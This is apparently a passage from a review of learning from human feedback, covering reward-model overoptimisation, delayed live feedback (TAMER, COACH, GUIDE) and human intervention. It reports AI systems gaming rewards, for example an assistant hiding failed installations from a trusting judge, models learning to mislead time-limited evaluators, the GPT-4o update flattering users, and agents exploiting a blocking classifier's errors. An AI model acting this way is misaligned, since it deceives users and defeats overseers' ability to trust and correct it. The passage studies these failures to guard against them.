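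One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves a blank log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −10, and half of all attempts fail. The true average values are

honest log: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−5) = 2.5

suppressed errors: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

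The person who sees a blank log thinks there is a probability p that it hides a failure. Otherwise, they assume that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. To them, a blank log is therefore worth −10p, and suppressing errors appears to be worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10p) = 5 − 5p

This is more than 2.5 whenever p is below one half, so a trusting judge teaches the assistant to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues varied the judge's suspicion in a small simulation, and the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly at exactly the point their theory predicted.

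Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the person prefers not to read a long log. If the person suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to produce the long log anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and call the hiding of failures deceptive inflation, though neither term implies that the agent intends anything.

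They proved that at least one of the two must occur whenever training favours a worse policy over the best one for this reason. The core of the proof is short. On average,

apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

If the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, the last two terms must account for the difference. Either the judge overestimates the learned policy more than the best one, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge who always sees the same thing in the same situation. It also covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, but it doesn't give the size of the loss.

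A program given an exact account of what the judge sees and believes can do better, though not always. For example, when an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the judge's answers reveal only an average value for the two cases. In four small tests, accounting for the judge's limited view produced the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, the assistant still learned to hide errors. Finding out what a judge believes would also be hard in practice, so giving judges a full view of some episodes may be easier, even though it takes more resources.

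Limited time can have the same effect as a limited view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a language model's answers. After training on a reward model, the model was no better at the tasks, but people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and 18.3% for programming. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the experiment is not good evidence of how strongly ordinary training does so.

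### Loopholes where nobody has labelled

A reward model can also fail when every label is correct. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement over the original runs, in which agents learned while the reward model was still being trained. The new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they were clearly reward hacking, since the predicted reward kept rising as the true score collapsed.

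The reward model had learned from clips of the original agent. A new agent develops differently during training and reaches situations that those clips don't cover, where the model's predictions are partly guesswork. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent toward situations where those predictions are too high.

Errors in timing can create loopholes even in familiar situations. The learned rewards generally matched the true score closely across 1,000 steps, but less closely across 25. Suppose the model gives a reward when the agent approaches a treasure instead of when it picks the treasure up. The total for an episode of normal play is about right, but an agent can earn more by repeatedly approaching the treasure without taking it.

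In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface with the divers it has rescued. The agent never learned to surface, partly because it is hard to learn the relative sizes of rewards from people's choices, and the labels didn't show how much more surfacing with divers is worth than shooting enemies. The experiment had also replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by continuing to shoot.

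*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* found a similar problem when all the labels came at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Early clips presumably show the agent losing many points and winning few, so the reward model mostly learns that missing the ball is bad. The paper explains that the model captures only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

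### How far can an agent safely optimise a learned reward?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

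The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The expression under the root is the same divergence that serves as a penalty in direct preference optimisation. The true reward, compared with the starting policy, followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

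α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain has fallen to zero. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

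Two effects shape the curve. Choosing the answer with the highest predicted reward favours answers that the reward model overrates. If the model's errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, only half of the predicted gain is real, but true quality still rises. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

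The policy could reach a higher true reward when the reward model was larger or trained on more labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from that policy. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. To know when to stop, a developer needs some measure of true quality apart from the reward model.

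Removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train the policy directly on preferences, when GPT-4 judged the answers. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse.

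Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe neatly. Their model treats answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. In the simplest case, where every answer could suit every prompt, the average gain is at most

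σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

where K is the permitted divergence, or d². The divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget the policy misses possible gains, and with a larger one it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The researchers tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though growth with ln M fitted nearly as well. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The pattern also held when the simulated judge was so noisy that a third of the labels changed, which again suggests that random mistakes do limited damage. However, the researchers found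 each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do, and they chose all the pairs before any optimisation began.

### Does continued labelling repair the reward?

The usual answer to reward hacking is to keep collecting human feedback during training. When an agent finds a loophole, the behaviour appears in the clips, people mark it down, and the reward model learns to penalise it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, they saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. In Pong, more human labels improved the agent considerably, even though people's priorities differed from the game's scoring.

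Gao and colleagues estimated that if developers of a language model collect new labels and retrain the reward model k times at equal intervals, the true reward should increase by β × d × ln k. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4 × β × d, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount again. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New labels reduce only the loss that comes from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the effect of random errors remains.

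Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a larger reward model as the labeller. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping all the old labels worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover. With one method of continuing them, the average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had newer labels.

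Continued labelling works reasonably well when the labeller is always right, always available and sees everything that matters. But people have to see a fault before they can correct it. In the fullest labelling schedule used by Ibarz and colleagues, each round of 100,000 steps contained 4,000 clips' worth of play, and people saw about 25 randomly chosen clips on average. They would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing a trick in a given round if it appeared in one clip in 1,000. The chance rises to 93% if it appears in one clip in ten, but by then the trick is already a large part of the agent's behaviour. This delay does little harm in a simulator, and contractors could label new clips every six hours or so.

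Contractors also work at uneven rates, so many of the labels may cover the same narrow part of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* lists this as a possible reason why human labels were less useful than simulated ones.

People also have to recognise a fault before their feedback can correct it. More labels would not have exposed the robot's fake grasp, and contractors who prefer hitting the ball to scoring will keep teaching the agent that preference.

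### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

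OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check on a model that had learned partly from users' approval, because people who enjoy flattery will probably reward it in training and again in a trial.

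The users may have been right about which answers they liked. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at that moment, and may be weak evidence of whether it leads them to a good decision a week later. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and users' reactions had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in a trial prefer the new version.

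## Can people give feedback fast enough while an agent acts?

A person can give evaluative feedback, such as a button press, while the agent is acting, so the agent can start learning from it within seconds. But the person has to see what the agent did, judge it and press the button, and by then the agent is doing something else.

### Which action did the person mean?

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, estimate that feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action it refers to. If an agent takes 15 actions a second, a signal may refer to any action from 3 to 12 steps back. For Hopper, which takes 125 steps a second, it may refer to any action from 25 to 100 steps back. A program that assigns each signal to the latest action will nearly always assign it to the wrong one.

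Slow tasks hardly have this problem. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses a version of Tetris in which the agent places less than one piece a second, so people can judge each placement separately. In Knox and Stone's experience, several seconds between actions is enough for this, but several actions a second is too fast. Researchers can slow down a simulator, though this may change the nature of the task, and they can't slow down a real helicopter.

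Working out which action a feedback signal refers to helps the agent do better next time, but it can't stop the action the person disliked. To stop that action, someone would have to take over or block the agent in time.

### TAMER: spreading the signal over recent actions

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the feedback a person would give for action a in situation s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the person keeps punishing that action, its predicted feedback eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent switches to that one. When the person gives no feedback, TAMER leaves H unchanged, because the person may be distracted or already satisfied.

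For fast tasks, TAMER needs a probability distribution f(x) for the person's delay of x seconds. If an action began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, its share of the credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

This is the probability that the person meant that action, assuming that each signal refers to exactly one. Knox and Stone tested the method on Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, the credit is:

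| When the action took place | Part of it in the 0.2–0.6 second range | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The program describes each action and its situation with a list of numbers, and averages these lists using the credits as weights. Calling the result x, the signal h and the model's weights w, it then updates

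w ← w + step size × (h − w · x) × x

Suppose the model predicts feedback of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three actions that receive credit. The combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.2. If the person signals +1, the error is 0.8, and the update raises the predictions for all three actions, mostly for the two earlier ones. Some of this credit will go to the wrong actions, but over many signals, an action that people like should receive more praise than blame.

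Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. In the first five episodes, these agents reached the top faster on average than two versions of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, one tuned to learn quickly and the other to do well over 20 episodes. After that, the version tuned for 20 episodes did about as well as the human-trained agents. The agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that version. The experiment shows that people can train a fast agent this way, but Knox and Stone didn't test a version of TAMER that ignored the delay, so we can't tell how much the credit formula helped.

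In Tetris, where the formula wasn't needed, nine people trained agents that were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most other methods had learned almost nothing by then, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

### COACH: a fixed shift and a fading trace

MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, adjusts the policy directly instead of predicting feedback. It assumes a fixed delay of d steps and keeps a running record, called an eligibility trace, of how to make the agent's past actions more likely. At each step it updates

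trace ← λ × trace + gradient of ln π(action taken d steps ago)

θ ← θ + α × signal × trace

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π for the probability the policy gives an action, and α for the step size. The gradient is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely. Praise moves the policy in the direction of the trace, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Because λ is less than 1, older actions count for less.

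The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. They set the delay d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, the shortest typical reaction time, and relied on the trace to cover longer delays. With λ at 0.95, an action from 0.8 seconds before the button press gets about 40% as much weight as one from 0.2 seconds before. The trainer could also give a stronger reward of +4, which used a λ of 0.9999. That trace takes almost four minutes to fade by half, so it can reinforce a long sequence of actions.

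The trainer used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. One was to approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was close. Another was to drive to a cylinder. The trainer taught this by first getting the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lure it to the cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used training strategies that COACH was designed to support.

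### Does ignoring the delay do harm?

Suppose an agent in a maze steps towards the exit and then away from it. If praise for the first step arrives one step late and the program doesn't correct for the delay, it rewards the agent for moving away.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested delayed feedback with a simulated observer that approved of steps towards the goal and disapproved of all others. Its signal arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The researchers say that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, though their maze results didn't show harm. Adding undelayed feedback to the ordinary reward helped the agent learn, but with delayed feedback it did about as well as an agent with no feedback.

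Their own method learns two functions separately. Q estimates the return from the task's reward, as in ordinary Q-learning, and H predicts the person's feedback. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. The person's feedback therefore guides early exploration, and the task's reward gradually takes over. Because feedback arrives late, the program applies each signal to all the recent actions the person might have been judging. It gave equal probability to delays of zero, one and two steps. Those probabilities were wrong, but the method still learned faster than the alternatives in both the maze and a taxi game.

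The agent that combined feedback with the task's reward also coped best when the observer left after 30 episodes. An agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving then, while the combined agent kept learning from the reward. However, the feedback was delayed by at most two steps, which is much easier to handle than the 3 to 12 steps of delay for an agent that acts 15 times a second. A small robot car also learned a maze from a person's facial expressions, even though the program misread about 15% of them, but this was only a demonstration.

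Brain signals could shorten the delay. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reports that electrodes on the scalp can pick up a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after a person notices an error, and a positive one after 200 to 500 milliseconds, without the person pressing anything. But a program has to separate these peaks from other brain activity and will sometimes get them wrong. The negative peak's range of 80 to 300 milliseconds alone covers about 27 of Hopper's steps.

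### Does praise mean "good" or "better than usual"?

Even if a program can match feedback to the action a person meant, it still has to interpret that feedback. The simplest option is to treat feedback as a reward and maximise its sum. But the agent may then repeat a movement because it earns praise, like the Atari agents that got stuck in reward pits.

Knox and Stone argue that a trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the feedback directly labels the action as good or bad. Their TAMER agent therefore picks the action with the best predicted feedback and doesn't add up future feedback. This removes the incentive to repeat actions to collect praise, but it assumes that the same action deserves the same feedback throughout training.

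MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people judge an action relative to what the agent usually does. They model feedback as the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the expected return from taking the action and then following the current policy, and V is the expected return from following the current policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. The middle action has an advantage of about +3, and deserves praise, when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but its advantage drops to about −3 once the agent nearly always takes the best one. The best action's advantage falls from +6 to 0 as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it. Some preference models use regret, which compares an action with the best available one rather than with the agent's usual behaviour.

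To see which assumption describes people better, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green squares. The workers learned beforehand that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two rounds, the dog walked through the green squares, took a needlessly long detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

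| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the same step after bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise, so their feedback depends on what the agent was doing before. But it doesn't exactly fit the advantage formula. A dog that had always taken the detour would score 0 under the formula because it was behaving as usual, yet people rated it at −18.3. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

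How an algorithm interprets feedback affects what the robot learns. In one test, the trainer gave the TurtleBot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but under TAMER it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it once for this. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for an action makes that action more likely.

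If feedback equals the advantage, COACH improves the policy until no small change would make it better. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) also proves that a variant, E-COACH, converges with such feedback. In practice, people can't see the policy and have to estimate it from the agent's behaviour.

### GUIDE: continuous feedback from 50 people

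Many earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Participants moved a mouse up and down a scale to show how well the agent was doing, instead of pressing buttons. This let the program read a score at every step, including values between good and bad.

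GUIDE adds this score to the task's own reward and trains the agent on the sum. Like COACH, it assumes a fixed delay, but its delays are much longer, at two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. The researchers chose these figures by trying the tasks themselves, and used the same figures for everyone. Judging whether an agent is searching a maze well presumably takes longer than reacting to a single mistake. While the person gives feedback, a neural network learns to predict it. After ten minutes the network replaces the person, and training continues for another ten.

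In Find Treasure, the agent sees only the parts of the maze it has explored and has 15 seconds to reach the treasure. In Hide and Seek, it has to catch a moving opponent. The results were:

- In Bowling, all the methods scored about the same, with GUIDE slightly ahead.
- In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback. It reached that algorithm's final level in half the time.
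- GUIDE also beat an improved version of TAMER in the maze games, by up to 40 percentage points averaged over all 50 trainers.

GUIDE also used the task's reward and the TAMER agent didn't, so comparing the two doesn't show that a sliding scale is better than buttons. The comparison with agents trained without human feedback is fairer. Part of the gain came from better exploration, since after two minutes of feedback the agents were already searching the maze more efficiently.

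The trainers also differed a lot. Before the experiment, they took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and recognising rotated shapes. People with higher scores trained better agents (p = 0.001). Trainers with quicker reactions tended to get better results in Hide and Seek, perhaps because a fixed delay of one second fits some people better than others.

### Turning drifting scores into comparisons

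Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for signs of it in the recordings from the GUIDE study. They found that very similar behaviour often received very different scores at different times. In Find Treasure, for example, a person might reward wandering at first and later punish it because the agent should be heading for the treasure. A network that learns to predict the scores would then give wandering an average score that reflects neither standard. The recordings alone can't show whether people had changed their standards or were just inconsistent.

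Ji and Chen assume that standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, turns the scores into comparisons:

1. Take ten consecutive pieces of behaviour and their scores, which cover five seconds.
2. Compare every piece with every other, which gives 45 pairs.
3. Call a pair equal if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, and otherwise prefer the piece with the higher score.
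4. Move the window forward by one piece and repeat.
5. Train a reward model on all the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

On a scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.2 and 0.6 produce a preference, while scores of 0.2 and 0.25 count as equal. If a person becomes stricter and lowers every score by 0.5 over several minutes, the comparisons hardly change. Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 scores, which give almost 11,000 pairs. A person could make only 120 to 200 comparisons in that time, but the pairs overlap heavily and add no information beyond the original scores.

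A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the 50 people's reward models. Each model votes on every pair, and the share of votes for the first piece becomes the label for training a final model. If 35 of the 50 models vote for the first piece, the label is 0.7.

Ji and Chen collected no new feedback. They continued training the agents from the GUIDE study from the point where the person stopped:

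| Task | Human feedback per person | Further training | One person's model | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Beat GUIDE with the top 15 trainers | Beat GUIDE |
| Find Treasure | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | Beat GUIDE with the top 15 trainers, but fell slightly below it with all 50 | Beat GUIDE and the expert-designed reward |
| Hide and Seek | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | Beat GUIDE with the top 15 trainers | Beat GUIDE and the expert-designed reward |

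The top 15 trainers are those with the highest scores on the six tests. The expert-designed reward, which existed only for the maze games, gave the agent points for exploring and for getting closer to the target. Zhang and colleagues had treated it as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve. Voting beat this reward, though a better-designed one might have outperformed voting. Voting also used over eight hours of feedback on each maze game, so its results don't show what one person can achieve in ten minutes.

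Agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second window and compared scores from the whole session. This is better evidence that people's standards change over time than the fact that similar clips got different scores, because random inconsistency would affect scores given close together as much as those given far apart. In Bowling, training one model on everyone's scores worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the two maze games.

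### Should the system ask, or wait for people to speak up?

GUIDE's trainers only had to give feedback, but people who work beside a robot also have their own jobs to do. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people sorted crates by colour in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot brought new crates and took the sorted ones away. The robot sometimes crossed paths with two others, and it stopped automatically if it came within a metre of anyone. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

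For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they wanted. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires on how safe they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

| | Requested by the system | Volunteered by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |
| Effect on the odds of a thumbs-up of feeling one unit safer | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

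The last row comes from the researchers' statistical model. When the system asked for feedback, people's answers were almost unrelated to how safe they later said they had felt. When people volunteered feedback, those who had felt less safe were clearly more negative. The size of the difference is uncertain, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

The extra requested answers may not have added any information. Requested answers were positive 93% of the time, so each carried at most 0.37 bits, while volunteered answers were positive 78% of the time and carried at most 0.76 bits each. Over a session, that is at most about 3.4 bits for requested feedback and 4.0 for volunteered feedback.

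One explanation is that a person can volunteer feedback just after the robot comes too close, while a scheduled question may appear when nothing is wrong. Coroiu and colleagues point out that their questions also appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. The automatic stop also kept the robot from hitting anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" in that sense.

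Coroiu and colleagues' estimates don't support their further suggestion that volunteered feedback responds more to physical danger. The interval for the difference includes zero, and in the volunteered group, the answers were almost unrelated to how close the robot had come to colliding with the person.

The results don't show another weakness of volunteered feedback, because the researchers excluded four more people for giving none. A real robot would have learned nothing from these people, whether they were content, were busy or had forgotten about the button. The robot in the experiment didn't learn from anyone's feedback, so we don't yet know which kind would produce safer behaviour.

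### Effort and fatigue

In Coroiu and colleagues' experiment, people who answered more questions didn't find the work noticeably harder, and they spent about as long on each question as people who answered fewer. But nine thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers in at most 15 minutes is a light load. The researchers didn't measure fatigue, and the results could be very different over a full shift.

Other tasks can also distract people from giving feedback. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, had 13 people train a simulated robot's left arm to copy the movements of its right. The participants gave less feedback when they also had to send control signals by flexing a wrist, although the quality of these signals didn't drop significantly. People who are busy operating a machine may therefore give little feedback when it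 is most needed.

Several studies have found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which may be because they are tired or because they have less to correct. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, most people stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. TAMER and COACH can handle both cases, since they change nothing when no signal arrives. GUIDE reads the mouse position continuously, so if a tired trainer looks away with the mouse resting near the top of the scale, the agent presumably keeps receiving positive feedback.

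## What can be done when events outrun the people watching?

Events can outrun people in three ways. A single action may be over before anyone can react. An agent may do more than people have time to review, even if each action is slow. And conditions may change so quickly that people's earlier demonstrations and preferences no longer fit. These problems need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog, for example, but it doesn't help someone who has a quarter of a second to prevent a crash.

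The average person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, as Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) note in *At Human Speed*. A video game running at 60 frames a second shows 15 new frames in that time, and an agent can respond to each one.

### Taking control from the agent

If a person can react in time, the most direct remedy is to intervene by taking over from the agent, correcting it or blocking its next action. DAgger instead often has the operator label actions without controlling the vehicle. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that labeling this way is difficult because people steer by watching how the car responds. When control switches at random between the operator and the agent, the car also seems to respond late.

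Their method, short for human-gated DAgger, leaves one of the two in full control at any time:

1. The operator records ordinary demonstrations, and the agent clones them.
2. The agent drives while the operator watches.
3. If the car gets into danger, the operator takes over and steers it back to safety.
4. The program records the operator's actions during this recovery and adds them to the training data.
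5. The operator hands back control.
6. After several drives, the agent trains on all the data collected so far.

In the tests, a car wove between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Every method started from the same 10,000 steps of demonstrations and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning, judged by how often the car crashed or left the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent lag made the operator's labels worse.

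They also trained a real car on a road with simulated obstacles. A separate safety driver sat ready throughout, so nobody's safety depended on how fast the trainer reacted. The researchers say the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and respond to danger.

Robot arms move slowly enough for a person to correct them as they work. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines these corrections with demonstrations and reinforcement learning on the real robot. It reached nearly perfect success rates on tasks such as precise assembly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

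Car drivers can take much longer to respond. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers travelling at 70 miles an hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when prompted, during which the car would cover about 60 to 800 metres. The prompts were not urgent, and people respond faster in an emergency. But the operator in human-gated training gets no prompt and has to notice the danger unaided.

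A program can learn to intervene in the person's place. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block disastrous actions, then trained a classifier to make the same decisions. The classifier prevented every disaster in games where disasters were easy to recognise, but only some where they were more complicated, because the agent reached situations that it misclassified. Such a classifier reacts at machine speed, but an agent can exploit its errors, as it can those of a learned reward.

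### Learning from an intervention that came too late

Agents also learn less from late interventions. Suppose a robot drifts off a path and the operator takes over just before it hits a tree. The recording shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the operator. With the same amount of data, agents trained by the human-gated method earned an average reward of 4,165 when interventions came promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

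An earlier method, EIL, treats the moments just before a person intervenes as bad and all others as good. This works if people step in at once. If they step in after a long delay, those moments include harmless actions as well as the mistake, and penalising all of them worked badly in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

In one method, operators report afterwards how late they stepped in, on a scale from 1 to 4. At level 1 the agent has made only a minor mistake, at level 2 it will crash within ten steps, at level 3 it needs rescuing immediately, and at level 4 it is too late. The program turns these answers into comparisons between short stretches of driving. If an operator who tolerated mistakes up to level 3 took over during stretch A, and an operator watching for level 1 mistakes let stretch B pass, then A must have been worse. If instead the tolerant operator let B pass and the strict one interrupted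 A, the program could not rank them, because B might contain serious mistakes that the tolerant operator accepted.

A network then learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula with costs in place of rewards. Similar actions occur in many stretches, so the network can gradually distinguish actions that lead to takeovers from those that only happen to precede them. The policy learns to copy the operator during recoveries and to avoid actions with a high learned cost the rest of the time.

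Comparisons alone didn't constrain the cost enough, and nearly every run on a simulated highway failed. Zhu and colleagues therefore also added random errors to the operator's recorded actions and trained the network to output a cost equal to the size of the error.

People acted as operators in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

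| Task | Human-gated DAgger | EIL | Ordinary comparisons | Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 44% | 46% | 40% |

On the highway, the new method's car also travelled almost twice as far as the human-gated one. Part of this gain came from extra recordings of the car driving unsupervised, with crashes marked as level 4. Without these recordings, 50% of runs failed. When the program used the level of lateness operators had been told to aim for instead of the level they reported, 58% of runs failed, so it matters that operators report their lateness honestly and fairly accurately.

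The delays were partly artificial, because the researchers asked operators to become more tolerant as training went on. But they also found that operators often reacted too late unintentionally, or waited to see whether the car would recover. The method makes these late interventions more useful for later training, but it can't prevent the crash when an operator intervenes too late.

### Moving the judgement to another time

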